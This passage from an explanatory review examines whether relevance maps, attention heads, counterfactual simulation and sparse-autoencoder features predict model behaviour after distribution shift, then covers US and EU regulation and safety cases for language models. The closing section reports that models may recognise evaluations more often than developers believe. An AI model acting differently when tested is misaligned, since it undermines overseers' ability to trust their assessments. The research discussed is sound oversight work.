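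On average, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet's validation images. It rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, where objects appear at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. The gains were smaller on drawings and sketches, which often have no background. Classes that did not appear among the 1,500 images gained about as much on the shifted datasets as those that did.

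Outlines made by software worked just as well as outlines drawn by people, with average gains of 6.1 and 5.0 points on the same two shifted datasets. The method therefore doesn't need human judgment, although the software's outlines still contain information about where the object is. The researchers also removed one term at a time, and these are the results for the base-size standard vision transformer:

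| Tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| All three terms | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 |
| No background term | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 |
| No object term | 80.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 |
| No confidence term | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 |

Removing the confidence term, which has nothing to do with explanations, lowered accuracy on the shifted data more than removing the background term did. In a second model, DeiT-B, removing the background term lowered accuracy more and eliminated most of the gain. The comparison doesn't include tuning with the confidence term alone, which would show how much of the gain is unrelated to relevance maps, or tuning with outlines taken from other images, which would show how much depends on marking the right place.

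Data from the same study allow a small test of whether maps can forecast accuracy after a shift. Chefer and colleagues measured how well each model's maps overlapped with object outlines on ImageNet photographs, before any shift. Across the seven models before tuning, those with greater overlap tended to have lower accuracy on ImageNet-A (correlation −0.91), but those with higher ID accuracy tended to have higher accuracy there (0.94). The model with the worst maps, a large transformer with 43.6% overlap, had the highest ImageNet-A accuracy, 34.7%. DeiT-S had 60.7% overlap and only 8.3% accuracy.

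Seven models is a small sample, and the large transformer strongly influences the result, but the correlation for the maps is still −0.68 without it. Tuning, however, improved the maps and accuracy of all seven models, and those whose maps improved most also tended to gain more accuracy (a correlation of 0.60). The results favor the training claim but go against the ranking claim, because a reviewer who chose among the seven original models by their maps would have chosen badly.

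### Penalizing the background in every class's heatmap

ISNet applies a similar penalty during the whole of training. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among each unit's inputs according to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a unit's total of 10, and the unit has a relevance of 5, the inputs receive 3 and 2. The training objective, as Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, give it, is

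$$L_{\text{IS}} = (1 - P)\, L_{\text{C}} + P\, L_{\text{LRP}}$$

where $L_{\text{C}}$ is the classification loss, $L_{\text{LRP}}$ penalizes relevance in the background and $P$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. People can draw the masks that define the background, or software can produce them. The finished network doesn't need them.

Bassi and colleagues also point out that the usual practice of explaining only the winning class can miss the background's influence. Suppose an X-ray scores 2 for COVID-19 and 3 for healthy, and a mark at the border then lowers the healthy score to 1. COVID-19 now wins because of the mark, but its own score hasn't changed, so its heatmap doesn't highlight the mark. A reviewer who sees only that heatmap would miss the mark's effect. To avoid this problem, the original ISNet penalized background relevance in a separate heatmap for every class. This becomes slow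 with many classes, but the faster versions need only one or two heatmaps per image.

The original study, *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, planted artificial signals in image backgrounds and found that they could not influence ISNet's decisions. This is better evidence than a clean heatmap, because it shows that the penalty changed what the network responds to. The researchers then trained networks to detect COVID-19 and tuberculosis in X-rays from mixed sources and tested them on X-rays from other sources. ISNet did best on both diseases. Bassi and colleagues report that their faster versions of ISNet also outperformed several competing designs on COVID-19 X-rays from hospitals and cities not represented in the training data.

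The most informative comparison is with a system that erases the background and then classifies what remains. Neither this system nor ISNet relied on the background, so a reviewer who checked only for that would have passed both. On COVID-19, only ISNet did better than the erasing system, but on tuberculosis the erasing system did less well on outside data. Because the comparisons are between network designs rather than between correct and scrambled masks, they don't show how much of ISNet's advantage comes from the masks.

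### Masks that a network learns for itself

Human outlines are expensive, and general-purpose segmentation software sometimes marks the wrong thing. In the ALIGN method, Hong and colleagues train a second network, the masker, to mark the important regions, and train the classifier to match its Grad-CAM maps to these masks. The masker's main goal is a large difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{dist}(x) = f_y\big(x \odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x \odot (1 - M(x))\big)$$

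Here $M(x)$ is the mask, $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 from the marked region alone and 0.2 from the rest, the difference is 0.7. Other terms favor small, smooth masks.

This objective does not distinguish an object from a shortcut. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and the classifier recognizes cows by the grass, a mask that selects the grass scores well, and the next round of training will reinforce the mistake. Hong and colleagues prove that models that ignore the background are less sensitive to changes in it, but they assume that the mask has correctly separated the object from the background.

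The researchers trained networks on one source of images at a time and tested them on the others. On VLCS, four collections of everyday photographs, ALIGN had the highest accuracy of the five methods compared in 8 of 12 pairings of training and test source. On Terra Incognita, wildlife pictures from four camera locations, it had the highest accuracy in only 1 of 12 pairings, but the highest AUC in 6. Its average accuracy was 65.9% on VLCS, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training, and 31.8% on Terra Incognita, compared with 31.1%. These results don't support the paper's statement that ALIGN consistently outperforms other methods on out-of-distribution data.

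As controls, the team switched off the mask-matching term or replaced the learned masks with segmentation software output or pixel brightness. Brightness doesn't indicate which pixels are important, so it works much like an arbitrary mask. On one VLCS collection, ID accuracy was 86.90% with brightness masks and 86.91% with learned masks. On the other three, learned masks were ahead by 0.1 to 2.4 points. Brightness masks gave higher accuracy than segmentation masks on all four collections, but using no masks was better than both on three of them.

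Hong and colleagues report these controls only for ID data, but one OOD comparison is possible. With mask matching switched off, ALIGN's reported ID scores are identical to those of an earlier method, DRE, which the team also tested on shifted data. ALIGN's average accuracy was 1.7 points higher than DRE's on VLCS and 0.9 points lower on Terra Incognita. If mask matching is the only difference between the two methods, it had no consistent benefit after a shift.

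### Attention trained on human gaze

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) tuned Google's ViT-B/16, a 2020 vision transformer, so that its attention would resemble maps of where people looked in 10,000 photographs. To isolate the effect of the human information, Knights gave a second copy the same training but shuffled the maps, so that each photograph came with the gaze map of another.

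The training objective also penalized changes in the model's final representation of each image:

$$L = L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the model's attention and the gaze map, and $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the final representation has moved from that of the original model. Knights weighted the two equally and updated only the attention layers, which contain about a third of the parameters.

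The tuned model's attention matched human gaze better than the original model's or the shuffled copy's on all five measures. Its preference also shifted from large objects to small ones, as in humans. The comparison with the shuffled copy shows that these changes came from the content of the human maps and not just from extra training.

But accuracy hardly changed. Knights compared the tuned and original models on ImageNet, on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet results were 89 times more likely if the two models were equally accurate than if they differed, and the ratio was over 200 for the other two tests. Knights presents this as good news, because the model's attention became more human without losing accuracy. For a reviewer, it means that the tuned model had clearly more plausible attention maps than the original but was no more accurate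 on shifted data.

The training objective partly explains this result. It kept the final representation close to the original, which kept the model's answers nearly the same. The tuning by Chefer and colleagues left the model freer to change its answers and raised ObjectNet accuracy by 5 points. The gaze maps also use mouse movements to approximate where people look when viewing pictures freely, rather than marking the evidence people would pick out for a label. Better rationales and a looser constraint might have produced a gain. But the experiment shows that developers can make a model's attention look much more human while barely changing its behavior.

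The same approach failed on ResNet-50, an older type of image network. The correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and human gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. An ordinary in-distribution accuracy test would have shown the drop in accuracy before release.

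## Can a language model's internals forecast its behavior on new inputs?

Knights greatly changed a model's attention while barely affecting its accuracy. Attention might still reveal how a model will handle unfamiliar data if nobody has tuned the model to show a particular pattern. Li and colleagues tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. All of their models were almost perfectly accurate on familiar data, so that accuracy could not help predict how they would handle unfamiliar data.

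### A bracket task that two rules solve

Each model reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and answers true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also close an earlier opening bracket, so the closing brackets cannot outnumber the opening ones at any point in the string.

| String | Opening minus closing brackets, position by position | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
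|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | training |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | OOD test |

The training data contain only strings on which the rules agree, so a model can learn either rule and make no mistakes on them. The out-of-distribution test consists of 1,000 strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an order that doesn't nest.

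Li and colleagues trained 270 models with at most 153,000 parameters each. They varied the number of layers (one to three) and attention heads per layer, the weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small), the random starting weights and the order of the training strings. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out ID strings. On the OOD strings, they scored "false" as the right answer, so a model that nests scores 100% and a model that only counts scores 0%. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. None of the one-layer models learned to nest, and two-layer models tended to nest more than three-layer models did.

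### Attention heads that track nesting

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each with its own weights for how much it draws on each earlier position in the input. Li and colleagues looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer.

They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$, and let $a(j)$ be the head's weight on that position. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold $t$ satisfies one of these conditions at every position:

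$$a(j) \ge t \iff o(j) < c(j) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a(j) \ge t \iff o(j) \ge c(j)$$

For example, with a threshold of 0.2, weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4 on `()))` meet the first condition, and weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 meet the second. Weights of 0.05, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05 meet neither. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

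The forecast is that a model with at least one hierarchical head on ID strings will nest on OOD strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the OOD test. The absence of such a head was much weaker evidence of how a model would score, because about a third of the models that scored above 50% had none.

The 96% also depends on how many of these models would have nested anyway. Li and colleagues therefore compared the forecast with one based only on a model's training settings (its layers, heads and weight decay). They tested both forecasts on two sets of models they had not used for fitting. One set had familiar settings, and the other had a held-out combination of depth and weight decay. The figures are AUCs for telling nesting models from the others.

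| Basis of the forecast | Familiar settings | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on ID strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics on ID strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already trained many models with the same settings would therefore have made better predictions by ignoring the attention patterns. The patterns were useful for models with new settings, where the training settings predicted little better than chance. The team measured all the patterns before the shift, so this is a real forecast, and it was better than what a developer could have predicted from ID accuracy.

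The general statistics in the second row of the table did slightly better than the hierarchical head, which raises a question about how much understanding contributed. These statistics, which include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, don't refer to nesting, and a statistical model combined them without anyone interpreting them. The head's advantage is that a person can see why it might be related to nesting, and could therefore propose it for a model whose OOD behavior nobody has seen.

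### A replication with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn statements into questions. In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, which are the same word in every training sentence.

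The two rules give different questions for the out-of-distribution sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

The predictive head in these models puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had one. The team reports that 76% of the models with the head mostly followed the main-clause rule on OOD sentences, and that 85% of the models that followed the rule had the head. These figures imply the following counts:

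| | Followed the main-clause rule | Did not | Share that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head present | 45 | 14 | 76% |
| Head absent | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All models | 53 | 26 | 67% |

A reviewer who approved only models with the head would have raised the chance of getting the right rule from 67% to 76%. This gain is useful because the models differed essentially only in their random seeds and all had perfect in-distribution accuracy, so the developer had no other way to choose between them. But about a quarter of the approved models would still have failed. On held-out models, the head had an AUC of 0.76.

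### What happens when researchers disable the heads

An attention pattern can predict which rule a model follows without helping the model carry it out. Li and colleagues tested for this by flattening the attention in the bracket models, so that every head gave equal weight to all earlier positions. If the hierarchical heads implemented the nesting rule, accuracy on the OOD strings should have fallen.

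The result depended on the type of head, which the team classified by its behavior on OOD strings. Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on violations. The far more common sign-matching heads did so only if the last bracket in the string was itself a violation, and otherwise favored the other positions. Flattening lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads but raised it in models with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads therefore correlated with nesting but interfered with it. Disabling one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

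If heads are classified by their behavior on ID strings, as reviewers would have to do, the surprise largely disappears, because flattening tended to lower OOD accuracy in models with either type of head. The two classifications differ because heads can change roles. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on ID strings consistently favored violations on OOD strings. A reviewer's correct description of such a head before the shift would have been wrong afterward.

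Causal tests on ID data were also a poor guide to OOD behavior. Flattening the attention lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average but changed OOD accuracy substantially in many models. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A reviewer who disabled the heads before release and saw no damage would often be wrong to conclude that the model didn't need them. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

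In the question-forming models, disabling the predictive heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the heads neither noticeably supported nor suppressed the rule. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket models as something that can happen, not as a general finding.

Eighteen of the one-layer models followed a third rule on OOD strings, answering "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. On ID data this rule would be right for every true string but only half of the false ones, an accuracy of 75%, so the models cannot have been relying on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on ID strings. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network.

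These models resemble the invented lesion detector whose scanner term had no effect until the scanner setting rose above 1. One-layer models never had hierarchical attention heads, which correctly suggested that they would not apply a nesting rule, but the analysis of the heads gave no indication that the first bracket would matter.

### Checking single answers in Llama 3

Huang and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with more than 50,000 times as many parameters as the largest bracket model. They tried to tell whether each of the model's answers was correct, rather than predict which rule it would follow in general.

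One of the tasks is to name the person mentioned only once in a short text. For the prompt "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to", the correct answer is Anna. According to earlier research on this task, a model determines whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then copies the name from that position.

The researchers use an interchange intervention to find where the model stores the position. They run the model on the prompt about Anna and Ben, where the answer is Anna, the first name, and save part of its internal activity. They then run it on a prompt about Carl and Dana, where the answer is Dana, the second name, and replace the same part of the activity with the saved copy. If the answer changes from Dana to Carl, that part holds the position "first". If it held the name itself, the answer would change to Anna.

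The part does not have to be a set of individual neurons. With $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ as the activity in the two runs, the replacement is

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

The rows of $Q$ are directions in the space of possible activity. The formula takes the component along these directions from the Anna run and everything else from the Carl run. The team trained $Q$ on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, so that the swaps would produce the expected answers as often as possible.

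Counterfactual simulation applies the same swap to a new prompt. Suppose the names in this prompt are in Chinese, and the text mentions Li Bai and Du Fu and then repeats Du Fu. The model answers Li Bai, the name that appears first. The researchers copy the position component from this run into, say, 20 English prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the model reached its answer in the usual way, it should now answer each English prompt with the name that appears first in it. If it does so for 19 of them, the score is 0.95, and the answer Li Bai is probably right. If the model had answered Du Fu but the copied component still led it to give the first name in the English prompts, the score would be near 0, and the answer would be suspect. To compute the score, the researchers need the model's answer to the new prompt but don't need to know the correct answer.

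### How well the scores identify correct answers

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own output) and with ordinary probes trained to recognize correct answers from internal activity at the end of the prompt. They fitted everything on ID prompts. The table gives AUCs for telling correct from incorrect answers, first ID and then OOD. Where the team tested several versions of a method, the table shows the best one.

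| Task | Change in the OOD prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the unrepeated name | Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Decide if a price is within a range | Different currency sign | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Name a city's country | Examples only from Suriname | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
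| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | Misleading extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 out-of-distribution settings. The price task shows why in-distribution results alone are a poor guide to choosing a method. The ordinary probe's AUC was about 0.05 higher than counterfactual simulation's on familiar prompts, but 0.23 lower when the prompts used a different currency sign. When the researchers reworded the prompts for the name task, the probe's AUC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

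On the multiple-choice exam, which covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, the advantage was small after the shift, and confidence was slightly better before it. Researchers don't know how the model solves such a wide range of problems, so the test could use only the mechanism that selects an option from the list. That mechanism can work perfectly even when the model picks the wrong option because it lacks the relevant legal knowledge.

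The method requires someone to have worked out the mechanism first. It also needs many additional runs for each new answer, and the team did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required. The tests covered only changes that leave the task the same, so they don't show what would happen if users started asking for something that requires a different mechanism.

Computing each score requires running the model on the new prompt, so the method can monitor a model in use but cannot certify one before release. A developer with unlabeled prompts from the new setting could use it before release to find answers that need checking. Someone would still have to choose a cutoff, and Huang and colleagues don't test whether a cutoff chosen on ID prompts would work on OOD ones.

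### Does a forecast need causes?

Huang and colleagues hold that a reliable forecast must draw on the causes of the model's behavior, but Li and colleagues disagree. The best evidence for the causal view comes from comparing the same kind of probe on different parts of the model's internals. With Chinese names, a probe on the component that stores the position had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a probe on background activity, which has no causal role in the task. Probes on the causal component did better than background probes in 7 of the 10 OOD settings. The difference was tiny in two of the other three, and in the third, the reworded name task, the background probe was ahead by 0.75 to 0.67.

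However, a component can have a causal role without being useful for forecasting behavior. Huang and colleagues found components in early layers that strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. The researchers suggest that the model computes these components properly even when it goes on to make a mistake. The bracket models also show that a causal role established on ID data may not hold on OOD data.

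Correlations can also weaken, as the forecast from attention heads did under new training settings. Before release, a reviewer typically doesn't have hundreds of similar models to learn from or new prompts to experiment on.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that attention patterns are a better basis for prediction than Lee and colleagues judged, at least in small models. The patterns may be less useful in large models, where individual attention heads matter less and the competing rules are rarely known.

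### Simplified copies that stop matching the model

A reviewer who analyzes a model's internals usually works with a simplified version of them, and might check that this version behaves like the original model on in-distribution data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the two still behave alike on out-of-distribution data.

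Researchers trained two-layer transformers to complete strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. An attention head finds relevant positions by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. The researchers simplified these lists by keeping only the directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training strings. They put the simplified head back into the model and compared the modified model's predictions with the original's.

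With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so forecasts based on the simplified model would have been too pessimistic about the original.

A different simplification, which put all of a head's attention on the single position with the highest weight, had the opposite effect. This copy matched the original well on familiar strings and on new structures, but did slightly better than the original on strings nested more than ten deep. A reviewer relying on the copy would have been too optimistic about how the original handles those deeper strings, even after checking the copy on new structures.

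The team also trained larger transformers on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads matched the original less well on the new languages. The drop was largest for a head that apparently helps copy words from earlier in the function. When the original model predicted a repeated word correctly, the version with that head simplified agreed 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in a new language. The drop was smaller for spaces and common keywords, and there was no drop on more deeply nested Java code.

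This may be because the features that vary most are not always the ones that matter for hard cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Two directions were enough to preserve the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. If the familiar data mostly require easy features, a simplification that drops the hard ones will look faithful until the data change.

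Friedman and colleagues point out that also fitting the simplification on out-of-distribution data might narrow the gap in some cases, but a reviewer would not have that data before release.

### Features that keep their label but lose their meaning

Sparse autoencoders were expected to give reviewers more reliable detectors, because a detector built from a few of their features, which people can often name, should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data. Two teams tested this in 2025 on versions of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024.

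In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors to recognize harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. The out-of-distribution test used requests from other datasets, some wrapped in unfamiliar text meant to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. A linear probe, which uses all of the activity and has no readable features, had an AUC of 0.999 on these requests. Detectors built from about 20 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did nearly as well on in-distribution requests but clearly worse on out-of-distribution ones.

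Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on the original activity and another on the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The second probe scored 0.0018 lower than the first on ID test requests and 0.048 lower on OOD requests, a gap more than 25 times as large. As with the simplified bracket models, a check on familiar data would have shown almost no loss.

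The features did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and the researchers realized that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have picked up the same shortcuts.

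In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, eight of which had an out-of-distribution test. On those eight, detectors built from autoencoder features often did worse after the shift than ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", did this with an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then tested the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The label reasonably described everything a reviewer would have seen before the shift, but it was too broad, and only a test in another language could show that.

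Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant features had caused the detectors to fail. They had one AI model describe the features and another rank them by relevance, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the OOD AUC by 0.024 in the living-room task and 0.052 in another, far less than the detectors had lost in the shift. Removing irrelevant features had helped the classifier of professors and nurses much more because its useful features still worked on the new biographies, while the detectors' relevant features stopped working after the shift.

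The autoencoder features again revealed problems in the data. One feature distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT samples were more likely to end in a period. The researchers could also find this difference by checking which words most strongly activated an ordinary logistic regression. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team calls its results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

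These experiments test detectors that read a model's activity, not whether the model itself behaves differently after a shift. A feature could stop responding to French while the model still handled French well. This is a problem for a review because the reviewer's conclusion was about the feature, whose meaning changed with the data.

### Newer work and larger models

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines cases in which a model seems to contain information that its answers don't show. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered "yes" to every question in one test, so its accuracy was no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger when "yes" was correct. Choosing a new threshold for that gap raised accuracy to 81%, without any access to the model's internal activity. Showing the model four worked examples raised it to 82%.

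Comparing a probe with the model's stated answers may therefore overstate what the internals contribute. This objection applies less to Huang and colleagues' results, because they compared their method with the model's confidence using AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

More capable models may also be easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fits a statistical model that treats a language model's beliefs as a hidden variable and uses them to predict its decisions. The researchers tested these predictions on kinds of instructions and subject areas left out of the fitting. For less capable models, the predictions were significantly less accurate than in the original setting. The researchers conclude that more capable models are more consistent across settings. This is encouraging for forecasting in general, but it doesn't show that a reviewer needs to examine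 neurons or attention heads to make forecasts.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes assessing a model's current run from predicting its later runs, a distinction that also applies to counterfactual simulation. It notes that most probes detect properties of the current run, such as whether the answer is true or whether the model is about to refuse. The paper trains a separate forecaster to predict, from one observed run, how consistently the model would answer if run again and how sensitive it would be to changes in the input. These predictions are closer to what an approver needs to know, but they still require a run on a related input.

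Internals can also help a reviewer decide which new inputs to try. Li and colleagues cite *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues of how a language model handles a counting task. The researchers predicted a specific way the model would fail from its attention patterns, then tested this by constructing an input that was a kind of visual illusion for the model. A reviewer could do this before release, because the unfamiliar input comes from the analysis rather than from users.

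## What a passed review is worth in an approval decision or a safety case

An analysis of a model's internals or heatmaps eventually has to inform the decision whether to release the model. How much a pass should count depends on the review's error rates.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate models, and 300 of them rely on a harmful shortcut. A lenient review passes 90% of the sound models and 60% of the faulty ones. A strict review also passes 90% of the sound models but only 10% of the faulty ones.

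A model without the shortcut can still fail after a shift, for example because a new scanner enlarges every image. Suppose that 20% of the models without the shortcut and 80% of the models with it will fail. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Models considered | Sound | Faulty | Share that are faulty | Share that will fail after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 700 | 300 | 30% | 38% |
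| Passed the lenient review | 630 | 180 | 22% | 33% |
| Passed the strict review | 630 | 30 | 4.5% | 23% |

The strict review removes most of the faulty models, but nearly a quarter of those it passes will still fail. Even a review that caught every model using this shortcut would leave a failure rate of 20%.

Developers rarely know either pass rate. The students who judged the husky classifier, for instance, never saw a sound model. The result also depends on how common faults are. If 600 of the 1,000 candidates were faulty, half of the models that passed the lenient review would be faulty.

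Resubmission makes a pass even weaker evidence. If the company sends each rejected model to a new panel, up to three times and without fixing anything, 94% of the faulty models will eventually pass the lenient review. About 29% of the approved models will then be faulty, almost the same as with no review. An approver should therefore ask how many times a model has been reviewed and what changed between reviews.

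A test on shifted data can be combined with a review. Suppose a test at a second hospital passes 90% of the models that will hold up and 30% of those that will fail. On its own, the test lowers the failure rate among passed models from 38% to 17%. After the lenient review it lowers the rate to 14%, and after the strict one to 9%. These figures assume that the test and the review make unrelated mistakes. If a shortcut is hard to see in a heatmap and also works at the second hospital, the test and the review will both pass the model.

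### What US and EU regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) lists transparency, documentation and human oversight among the agency's priorities. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles, which include expectations on testing. Under these principles, manufacturers should use test data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the training data, taking into account patients, equipment and sites. They should also monitor models in use.

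These principles are non-binding guidance. They discuss explanations in connection with the information users need and the performance of clinicians working with the model. In transparency principles published in 2024, the same three regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a model's logic when it is available. Neither document treats an explanation as evidence of a device's future performance.

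The FDA also lets manufacturers get advance approval for a plan to change a model, including by retraining it. The plan describes how they will test each new version. A review of the first version's heatmaps would be weak evidence about a retrained version, since even networks trained on heart recordings that differed only in their random seed had noticeably different heatmaps.

An independent test can measure how much a model's performance changes after a shift. Using 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centers, Borra and colleagues trained models on scans from one manufacturer or protocol and tested them on scans from others. The AUC fell by 0.05 on average.

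Medical AI in the European Union will have to meet the requirements of the AI Act as well as the existing rules for medical devices. The Act places its heaviest obligations on high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted industrial AI but not medical devices, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a newsletter from MedTech Europe, an industry association that had wanted a separate route for medical technology.

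The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, which include employment and education, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.
- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

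Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 15 separately requires accuracy and robustness, so a developer could not meet that requirement just by supplying good explanations.

Other articles require developers to test a system before selling it, against measures they have defined in advance. Their data must reflect the setting where people will use the system. After release, they must collect and analyze data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The Act does not specifically require a test at an outside hospital, although a developer might find it hard to show robustness without one.

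Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and a system that meets them will count as complying with the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Developers therefore still lack an agreed European standard for how much testing is enough.

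These texts offer little basis for Alharbi's claim that heatmaps from 15 test cases supported regulatory approval of a lung classifier. A manufacturer could use heatmaps to help document how a device works, but would still need evidence of its performance.

### Safety cases for language models

A hospital can name the next site where it plans to use a classifier. General-purpose language models have far more varied uses, and some of the feared failures would be too harmful to discover only after deployment. Some developers therefore write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

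The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is built this way. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior across many situations. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company supports the claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training, and an alignment assessment of the models.

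Four arguments are stronger than one only if they would fail for different reasons. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the alignment assessment, and it would also weaken the argument from earlier models to the extent that this argument relies on similar tests.

The independent evaluator METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the written report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Such a review can reveal gaps in an argument, but it can't independently verify the underlying measurements.

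### Interpretability as a "test set for safety"

Evidence from a model's internals could strengthen a safety case if it showed how the model would behave in untested situations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether models that appear safe in training will be safe in use. They added that the analysis would have to hold on out-of-distribution data.

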